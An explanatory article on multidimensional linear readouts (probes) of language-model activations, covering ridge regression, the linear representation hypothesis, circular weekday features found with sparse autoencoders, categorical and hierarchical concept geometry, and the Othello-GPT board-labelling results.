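# Multidimensional linear readouts of concepts in language models and how to interpret them

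## What is a multidimensional linear readout?

A multidimensional linear readout is a tool for interpreting what a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes internally. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and people can't tell what the numbers represent just by looking at them. A linear readout converts one of these lists into something a person can interpret, using only multiplication and addition. The result is often a single number, such as a score for how positive a film review is. A multidimensional readout returns several related numbers, such as a latitude and longitude, the coordinates of a point on a circle of weekdays, or the probabilities of three options. Researchers fit the readout on examples whose correct answers they know, then apply it to new text.

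The general technique is called "probing", and a readout of this kind is often called a "linear probe". Probing predates today's language models. In 2016, Alain and Bengio showed that simple linear classifiers could detect features such as the presence of a cat from the inner layers of image models, and that this worked better in deeper layers (recounted in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*).

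### Activations and the residual stream

A language model does not work on words directly. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number. The ID selects one row of a learned table, and that row, a vector (an ordered list of numbers), is the starting point for the token, as *Curved Inference* (2025) describes. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on the current position alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

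h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel, since every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Here, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. A word such as "bank" has different activations in different sentences because, after the first layer, its vector already contains information from the words before it.

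Every such model itself ends in a linear readout. After a rescaling step, a matrix turns the last activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this step the "final linear readout". A researcher's readout also applies a matrix to an activation, but the matrix is different, the activation can come from any layer, and the outputs play no part in the model's training.

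*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese open model whose larger version has 61 layers and a width of 7,168 numbers. The model carries four parallel residual streams at each position instead of the usual one. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this type and noted that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Anyone fitting a readout to such a model must choose between one stream, all four laid end to end, and the mixture of them that enters a layer. The algebra below is the same in each case.

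### The readout itself

With one output, a linear readout multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant c:

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c

Here d is the length of the activation. For several outputs, one writes a row of weights for each and stacks the rows into a matrix W. The formula becomes

y = Wh + c

where W has k rows and d columns, and the offset c and the output y each have k numbers. The output y is the decoded vector, and the k-dimensional space in which it is a point is the target space.

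A toy case can be worked by hand. Suppose a model follows a chess game, and someone has fitted a readout for the square of the white king. The target space is the board, with the file (the column, a to h) numbered 1 to 8 and the rank (the row) numbered 1 to 8. The activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 3). The weight matrix has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0.5, 1, −1), and the offset is (−3, 4). Then

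file = 1×2 + 0×(−1) + 2×3 − 3 = 5

rank = 0.5×2 + 1×(−1) + (−1)×3 + 4 = 1

The decoded vector is (5, 1), which is e1, the king's starting square. For other activations, the formula can give fractional coordinates, such as (5.4, 1.2), or points off the board, such as (9, 3), and these need an interpretation.

If the activation changes to (0, 1, 4), the readout still returns (5, 1), because the difference between the two activations, (−2, 2, 1), gives zero when multiplied by either row of W. A readout with two outputs depends on at most two directions of activation space, and these span its subspace. In a model of width 7,168, that leaves at least 7,166 independent directions along which an activation can change without changing the decoded vector.

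### Fitting and scoring

The weights come from known examples, inputs whose correct position in the target space is established independently of the model. Put the n activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H, put the n correct positions side by side as the columns of Y, and subtract the average column from each. Ridge regression then chooses the W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

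‖Y − WH‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors over all examples and outputs. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. Without this penalty the problem is often hopeless. Given 7,168 weights per output and 2,000 examples, infinitely many matrices typically reproduce the training answers exactly, and most of them are useless on anything new. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one line:

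W = YHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. YHᵀ measures how each output varies with each number in the activation. HHᵀ measures how those numbers vary with one another, and inverting it corrects for the overlap. The offset is the average target minus W times the average activation. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary least squares, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes, provided the inverse exists.

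*CAST* (2026), a paper on extending classifiers to new classes, derives the same formula and shows what the penalty does. Along a direction in which the data have spread σ, least squares uses the factor 1/σ and ridge uses σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 1, switching from least squares to ridge barely changes the factor where the spread is 10 (from 0.1 to 0.099) but cuts it about a hundredfold where the spread is 0.1 (from 10 to 0.099). Ridge therefore relies on directions in which the activations vary a lot and mostly discards those in which they barely vary. This is usually sensible, but ridge can miss a concept that the model stores in a direction with little variation.

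Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted their latitude and longitude readout this way in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, using the activation at the last token of each place name. They write one example per row, so their formula is the transpose of the one above, and the weights for each output form a column instead of a row.

A readout with thousands of weights can memorise, so its score on the examples that shaped it means little. Researchers split the known examples into a training set, which they use for fitting (and for choosing λ), and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. The usual score is R-squared:

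R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect readout has an R² of 1. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and a readout that does worse than that has a negative R². For a readout with several outputs, we can either average the R² values of the outputs or pool all the squared errors and compute a single R². Suppose one output has an R² of 0.9 and another 0.1. Averaging gives 0.5, but pooling gives 0.82 if the first output has nine times the variance of the second. Changing the units of one output changes the pooled R².

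Another common tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. Keeping only the first few directions gives a low-dimensional summary that a person can plot or use as input to a readout.

### One vector or many yes-no probes

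To find the king's square, someone could train 64 yes-no probes, one per square, instead of a two-output readout. Each probe outputs yes when its score passes a threshold. If they all work, their outputs identify the square, but they don't indicate that e1 is next to e2 and far from a8.

A vector readout does not get this from a better fit, because in the ridge formula each row of W depends only on the matching row of Y. Fitting the file and the rank separately and stacking the results gives exactly the same W as fitting them together. This holds for ordinary least squares, and for ridge as long as both outputs share one λ.

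The joint version treats the outputs as coordinates in one space. In that space, an error of one square is smaller than an error of seven, a move has a direction, and a point can lie between two others. This geometry comes from the person who decided to treat the outputs as the axes of a board, not from the regression.

A researcher can make the fit truly joint by adding a constraint that ties the outputs together. The usual constraint is low rank, which forces all the outputs to depend on a few shared combinations of the activation's numbers. For example, 64 outputs might depend on only two such combinations. Softmax also ties the outputs together, since probabilities must sum to one. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) train softmax probes with one row of weights per class and take the concept's subspace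 from those weights. This subspace has one dimension fewer than the number of classes, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The two designs can give different results on the same model. If the activations contained only the king's file and rank, the two-output readout would be perfect, but separate yes-no probes would work only for the four corners, because no straight line separates any other square from the rest of the board. Comparing the 64 scores with one another, as softmax does, would solve this. If the model instead had 64 unrelated directions, one per square, and no representation of the board's layout, the yes-no probes would succeed. The two-output readout would also succeed, because the fit can assign each direction the file and rank of its square. An accurate two-output readout is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the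 board's layout.

### The linear representation hypothesis

There is no obvious reason why a map as simple as y = Wh + c should find anything in a network full of non-linear steps. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis. In its one-direction form, each feature of the input has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

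h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

where each f is a single number and each v a fixed vector. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, put forward a subspace form:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f can now be a short list of numbers, and the columns of the matching V span the few directions the feature occupies. A well-known example is the days of the week, which form a circle and so need two directions. Such a feature is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

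Some confusion in the literature comes from conflating the two forms. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that his team's influential 2022 definition had mixed up two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. In his revised definition, linearity means that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which multidimensional features can also do. He considered linearity more fundamental than one-dimensionality because most existing methods would need little change to handle multidimensional features but would not work if features weren't linear.

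It is hard to say how far the linear representation hypothesis is true, partly because it is hard to state precisely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The strong version, that all features are single directions, already has counterexamples, and the weak version, that some are, is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. In their example, a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

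Lee and colleagues also describe three claims that Park and colleagues distinguish: that a concept occupies a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure it, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that these can be unified under a suitable definition of angle and length, but only for the model's last layer. A high R² at a middle layer supports the claim that a linear probe can measure the concept, but may not support the other two.

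### Decoding and encoding

A readout decodes a concept from an activation, which is the reverse of encoding a concept in an activation. The direction that best reads a concept can differ from the direction in which the model writes it, and Garg and colleagues formalize this difference. In an example adapted from theirs, a model has two-number activations, to which the feature "cat" contributes (1, 0) and the feature "happy" contributes (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (2, 1). Reading along cat's own direction, (1, 0), gives 2 instead of 1, because "happy" also adds 1 to the first number. The weights (1, −1) remove this interference, giving 2 − 1 = 1 for the happy cat and 0 for happiness alone.

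This matters for steering, which means moving activations in a chosen direction to change what the model does. People sometimes steer by adding a row of W to an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why this needs an argument. If we change the coordinates of activation space by an invertible matrix A, a steering direction v becomes Av, but a readout's weight vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though they have the same number of entries, and matching them up requires choosing an inner product, which defines distances and angles.

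Decoding scores are also a poor measure of how much a concept shapes the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but warned against concluding that identity matters more. They instead use an encoding probe, a ridge regression that works in the reverse direction and predicts the activation from known features. They then remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

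### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim about a concept is that it can be decoded, meaning that a readout recovers it on held-out examples. Even then, the readout may be using something correlated with the concept. Shen and colleagues give the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity, since most words nearly always belong to one category. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score from the first probe's, which removes the credit for memorising words.

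A stronger claim is that the model itself has the geometry of the decoded space. A good fit doesn't establish this because, as the chess case shows, the fit can build a board out of parts that aren't arranged like one. Looking at the activations directly, for instance with PCA, avoids fitting to the labels but still involves choices. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves lines and the dimension of a subspace but not angles or lengths, and that PCA depends on a chosen measure of length. Anyone who claims that two concepts lie at right angles, or that one gap is twice another, has to say which measure they use and why it suits the model.

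To explain behaviour, we most need to know whether the model uses the decoded space. Gurnee and Tegmark note that good prediction on held-out data does not show this, because information can be present in an activation without any later layer using it. Testing it requires an intervention, such as changing the activation during a run so that the king's decoded position changes from e1 to g1, then checking whether the model continues the game as if the king were on g1.

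## Which concepts need more than one dimension?

An accurate two-output readout doesn't show that a concept needs two dimensions. Combining a readout for temperature with a readout for politeness also gives points in a plane, but temperature and politeness are separate concepts. The subspace form of the linear representation hypothesis therefore needs a rule for distinguishing a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together. Engels and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2024 and used it to find circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year.

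### Irreducible features

In their definition, a feature assigns a short list of numbers to some inputs, those on which it is "active". A weekday feature might assign two numbers to every mention of a weekday and nothing to other text. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits the numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
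- **Mixture:** on some share of the inputs b is zero and only a varies, and these inputs never overlap with the rest.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable feature. By this rule, the map that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded, probably the best-known multidimensional readout, shows two features rather than one, though their independence is only approximate because real places cluster on continents. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, if each breed has its own axis and every dog is at zero on all the axes but one. A circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, y must be 0 when x = 1, and 1 or −1 when x = 0, so the coordinates depend on each other. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because rotating a circle about its center leaves it unchanged.

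Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b (how much knowing one reveals about the other) over 1,000 rotations, and a value near zero means the feature is separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a band around a line, with a half-width of one tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. Suppose seven equally common categories each have their own axis. A band at zero on the first axis then contains the other six categories, or 86% of the points. If the seven categories are evenly spaced around a circle instead, no band contains more than two of them, or 29% of the points. Both scores are continuous, so researchers have to choose the cutoffs.

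### How sparse autoencoders led to the circles

To search for such features without choosing the concepts in advance, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction. Each a, called a latent, is a number that the SAE computes from h, and most latents are zero for any given activation. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), this penalty is either the number of non-zero latents or the sum of their sizes. Training requires no labels. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

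Each latent has only one direction, so an SAE has no built-in way to represent a circle. Two perpendicular directions would span the plane, but using more can lower the penalty. Under the sum-of-sizes penalty, a point of length 1 halfway between the two directions adds 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, whereas it adds only 1 if a latent points straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that for a feature filling a whole circle or sphere, and a penalty that isn't too large, some extra direction always lowers the total loss, even though the original directions can already reconstruct every point. They also proved that when only one latent may be active at a time, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to 1/error for a two-dimensional feature and 1/error² for a three-dimensional one.

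A circle should therefore appear in the dictionary as a group of latents with similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA and the two scores to the result. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found the days and the months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, their combined score ranked the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so the scores narrowed the search but people still had to recognise the circles. The circles usually appeared on the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is more like a cone.

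They found few other interpretable examples and could not explain why. There may not be many, or most may have more than two dimensions, which their two-dimensional plots and scores would handle badly.

### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The number of correct answers varied a lot:

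| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles and still can't do the arithmetic, so having a circle is clearly not enough.

For the two larger models, they reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a two-output readout to predict (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)) for day number n. To change Monday to Thursday, they built an activation with Thursday's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt.

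The plane found by the SAE worked too. The measure of success was the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane gave −2.01, against −2.58 for the plane fitted to the labels. When both layer-8 planes were moved to layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted plane gave 0.029, which is no effect. This is good reason to think the SAE had found more than a convenient fit. The experiment shows that the plane is sufficient to supply the day of the week to the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the plane alone, because the averaging removed whatever else the activation contained.

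In ordinary text, the representations of the days of the week form seven separate points on a circle. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", the representation shifted towards Monday for the early phrase and towards Wednesday for the late one. They observed this in a plot and did not test it with an intervention. All these results date from 2024, and later work has tested the weekday circle more strictly.

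### How many dimensions do K categories need?

Animal classes, languages and film genres have no natural order, unlike weekdays. The centroids of K categories lie in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions, because the arrows from any one centroid to the others number only K − 1. For example, two points lie on a line, three in a plane and four in three-dimensional space. If none of the arrows is a linear combination of the others, the centroids are the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

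K categories can span at most K − 1 dimensions, but they may span fewer. The seven days of the week could span six, but the circle they form spans only two. Even unordered categories fit in a plane if the only aim is to pick the highest-scoring one, since each of K points around a circle is the furthest out in its own direction. But with four or more categories in a plane, a straight line can't separate every grouping from the rest. For example, if mammal, bird, fish and reptile are at the corners of a square, in that order, no straight line separates mammals and fish from birds and reptiles. If they are at the corners of a tetrahedron instead, a flat boundary can separate any grouping from the rest. In general, flat boundaries can separate every grouping of K points if the points span K − 1 dimensions, and by Radon's theorem at least one grouping fails if they span fewer.

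A concept may use fewer dimensions than its number of values allows. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a concept with K values a subspace of K − 1 dimensions. Verbal number has three values in this scheme (singular, plural and not applicable), but one dimension held a large share of the information. Changing it controlled the number of the verbs two models wrote. The same approach failed for French grammatical gender.

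Guerner and colleagues also describe a problem in measuring such subspaces. If a language used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, number would still be perfectly decodable after removing the correct number subspace, because it could be inferred from the verb. They avoid this by randomly pairing the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another, which breaks the correlation between verb and number.

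### Categories as polytopes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim about unordered categories, that models represent them as polytopes, solids with flat faces. The paper studies the vectors that a model's final readout uses to score each vocabulary token. For a feature such as "is an animal", Park and colleagues look for a vector whose product with the token vector is the same positive number for every animal word and zero for every other word. This fixes the vector's length as well as its direction, so the feature can be treated as a point. The points for mammal, bird, fish and reptile are then the corners of a polytope, and the category consists of all their weighted averages. The first version of the paper called these shapes simplices. The version published in 2025 uses the broader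 term "polytope" and reports tests on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

They also derived a rule for hierarchies. For example, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the differences between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" and between those for "bird" and "mammal", because changing the kind of animal should not change whether something is an animal.

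Angles depend heavily on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the token vectors, a change of coordinates that gives them equal spread in every direction. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critical LessWrong post, reports that the same code also produces simplices and right angles for nonsense categories and for a random, untrained readout matrix. Random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so near-right angles are expected by chance. A small example adapted from the post shows how the rule can hold for an invented hierarchy. Three tokens have unit vectors at right angles to each other, and the vector for their group, "bleggs", is their average. The group vector's inner product with any member is 1/3, and so is its inner product with itself, so it is exactly at right angles to the difference between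 a member and the group.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and reported new ones. Shuffling the token vectors destroys their meaning but keeps the overlap between parent and child word lists, and the right angles still appeared after shuffling. When the parent and child vectors came from separate words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, so the hierarchy result passed a fair test. The evidence for the polytopes is weaker, because almost any K vectors in a space this large form a simplex, and Park conceded that the individual words scatter somewhat around the corners.

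### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The right angles may also result from word statistics rather than a design for storing concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical layout from how often words appear near each other. In both word2vec, an early method for making word vectors, and large language models, successive principal components separate broad branches of WordNet first and finer ones later. This layout does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

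In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers instead of the final readout. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from the activation of "Tokyo" to a later activation of "Japan". Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of place activations. They fitted maps on some branches of a hierarchy, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time. Adding the new parent's direction and subtracting the old parent's made the new parent more probable in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

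Both figures peaked when the inverse map kept about 150–250 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. The five domains (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) did not share one subspace. A single map for all of them still decoded 66% of parents, but the success rate of edits fell to 36%. Sakata and colleagues also compared the shapes of the point clouds and found that the domains were closer to one another (average distance 1.88) than to ordinary text (4.87). So hierarchies seem to have similar layouts in different subspaces. Edits rarely worked for research topics. Across four models, decoding accuracy was 53–69%, but only 12–19% of edits succeeded.

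### Clouds and regions

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) model a concept as a distribution of directions. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they trained 1,000 yes-no probes on different random samples of the same examples and fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the resulting weight vectors. Directions drawn from near the centre classified about as well as the trained probes. In a test of steering a model from angry to joyful film reviews, the best joyfulness score was 2.98 using the distribution and 3.02 using a single probe, but at those scores the distribution produced less garbled text.

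I would be cautious about calling this cloud a multidimensional concept, because probes trained on different samples differ even if the concept has exactly one direction. The cloud measures how uncertain the fit is. It also doesn't identify a low-dimensional subspace, since the Gaussian has some width along every axis.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the assumption that one set of directions serves the whole activation space. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the space into regions and gives each its own centre and subspace:

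h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k span its subspace, and z gives the position within that subspace. Versions with 1,000 to 32,000 regions were trained on 100 million activations. A broad concept such as emotion covers several neighbouring regions.

Some variables can be changed using the centres alone, while others also need the offsets. On a test of changing which continent a model associates with a place, the method scored 85.7% in Gemma-2-2B, against 71.7% for SAEs, and the centres alone did just as well. On a multiple-choice task, where the relevant variable is the position of the right answer, using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. The continent depends mostly on which region an activation is in, whereas the answer's position depends on where in the region it lies. The method does not show how many dimensions a concept needs,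 because Shafran and colleagues set every subspace to ten dimensions for practical reasons.

### One plane or several separate features?

Some researchers think one-dimensional features are enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build on the one-direction form of the linear representation hypothesis and call its features "atomic". If they are right, larger SAEs should keep the features that smaller ones find. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while PCA directions mostly had no matches.

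On this view, the weekday circle could be seven features, one per day. If the directions for neighbouring days overlap more than those for distant days, PCA will still produce a ring, because the main components of a cyclic pattern of overlaps are a cosine and a sine. The scores of Engels and colleagues can't rule this out, since they are computed on two-dimensional projections, and the seven vertices of a six-dimensional simplex can form a seven-sided polygon when projected onto a plane.

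The theory does make a testable prediction. Peng and colleagues require any small set of atomic directions to be linearly independent, and three directions in one plane never are. If the seven days are atoms, their directions must therefore extend outside the plane. If we remove the plane and a readout can no longer recover the day, the days aren't atoms in this sense. If a readout can still recover the day, that is weaker evidence that they are atoms, because a correlated feature such as "weekend" could be responsible.

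Averaging the whole activations for Monday and Wednesday would separate the two accounts more sharply. On a circle, the midpoint lies in Tuesday's direction, at 62% of the radius, so the model should continue as if the day were Tuesday. With seven separate features, Monday and Wednesday are both half active and Tuesday is absent, so the model should be split between the answers for Monday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues came close to this test when they moved a point around the plane in Mistral and found that its angle determined the answer. But they had averaged away everything outside the plane, and without those components both accounts predict Tuesday.

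The circle could also be two one-dimensional features that happen to occur together, for example "near the weekend" and "early in the week". If they always occur together, ordinary text can't separate them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed could, since each separate feature should have its own effect whatever the value of the other. Weekday arithmetic counts against this version, at least if the model does the sum on the circle. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by θ = 103°, which gives

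new x = x cos θ − y sin θ

The new x depends on the old y, so neither coordinate can be updated alone.

The SAE evidence doesn't settle whether models represent the months as 12 atoms or as a ring. In Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 12 latents contributed most to the representation of months. Their alternative SAE, which gives each unit a small subspace instead of one direction, needed only two units, and the larger one contained the complete ring, but this SAE reconstructed activations less accurately overall. Concepts with only a few values are a poor test, because 12 atoms and a ring with text at 12 points can both produce 12 stable latents. A concept that varies continuously, such as hue or time of day, would be more informative. If it consists of atoms, the number of latents devoted to it should level off as the SAE grows, and the same directions should reappear. If it is a continuous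 curve in a plane, larger SAEs should keep dividing it into finer pieces.

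## How does one choose the space to decode into?

Before fitting a readout, a researcher has to write the correct answer for every known example as a list of numbers. These lists form the matrix Y in the ridge formula. The regression doesn't change them, so the researcher chooses the axes, their units and which answers count as close together. A poor choice can make the readout miss a concept that the activations contain, as black and white labels did in the Othello model mentioned earlier.

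### Where target spaces come from

Most target spaces come from one of six places, and each involves an assumption about the model.

| Source | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantities | The latitude and longitude of a city | The model stores the quantity in roughly the units of measurement |
| Human ratings | How pleasant and how exciting a word is (valence and arousal) | Raters agree, and equal steps on the scale mean equal differences |
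| A theory of the task | The board position after each move of a game | The model breaks the task down as the theory does |
| A graph of relations | A family tree, or WordNet | The number of links between two items is a meaningful distance |
| The main axes of the activations | The first few principal components | The directions that vary most are the ones that matter |
| The model's vocabulary | A score for every token | Earlier layers use the same directions as the last layer, and the concept fits in one token |

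A graph doesn't come with coordinates. Someone has to lay it out in space first, or fit a readout to the distances alone.

The vocabulary readout, usually called the "logit lens", applies the model's own final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It needs no fitting and its axes are already labeled, but the labels are tokens, so a researcher looking for the concept "peso" may have to accept the fragment "pes" as a match.

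### Othello: one board, two sets of labels

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. The discs are black on one side and white on the other. On each turn, a player places a disc and flips every opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of their own, so a square can change colour many times after someone first plays on it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, each represented by a token for one of the 60 squares that players can fill (the four central squares start full). The input included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but the model's top prediction for the next move was still illegal only 0.01% of the time.

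Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the activations. A short program can compute the exact position after every move, so they had perfect labels for all 64 squares, each of which is black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

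In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model, Othello-GPT, but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

Two later studies got the same result. For *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own version of the model. For *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Pranjal Garg measured the original model again on 1,000 new games. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the best layer.

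| Study | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| Garg | 74.5% | 98.6% |

The black/white probe's accuracy of 75% is close to what a readout would get with no information about colour. Averaged over a random game, about 47% of the squares are empty, so a readout that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest at random would score 47% + 26.5% = 73.5%. Garg also built a classifier that used no data from the model, only a record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring all flips. It scored 80%, so the probe's accuracy gives no evidence that the model tracks flips.

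### Flipping a square inside the model

Both original studies also edited the activations to test whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until their non-linear probe decoded the opposite colour there. They did this at several layers in turn, then had the model predict the next move. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the changed board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves omitted. Scored this way, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

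Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with vector addition. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear method. The simpler edit worked at least as well, which is strong evidence that mine/yours/empty is close to how the model represents the board.

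Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were most accurate there. In a model with only one layer, a linear probe could read the board with about 90% accuracy, but editing that board representation did not change the moves as it should have. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it may have a shortcut for crowded boards.

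### Frame of reference

Relabelling the discs matters so much because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. The first, m, is 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The second, t, is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The product m × t is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

Suppose the activation contains m and t but not their product. A linear score then has the form am + bt + c. A disc is black when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and these cases score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which average c. A disc is white when (m, t) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those scores also average c. So no choice of weights can put both black cases above both white ones. A non-linear probe can compute the product itself, which explains why the board looked non-linear in the first study.

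A researcher could discover this without guessing the right labels by fitting one readout to black's turns and another to white's. Within each set t is constant, so the colour becomes linear. When a single readout fails on a whole dataset but separate readouts work on each half, the frame of reference is a likely cause. The same problem could arise with "left" and "right" against compass directions, or "yesterday" against calendar dates.

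Nanda and colleagues concluded that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A spectator would naturally label the discs black and white, but the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when the discs are labelled as one's own and the opponent's.
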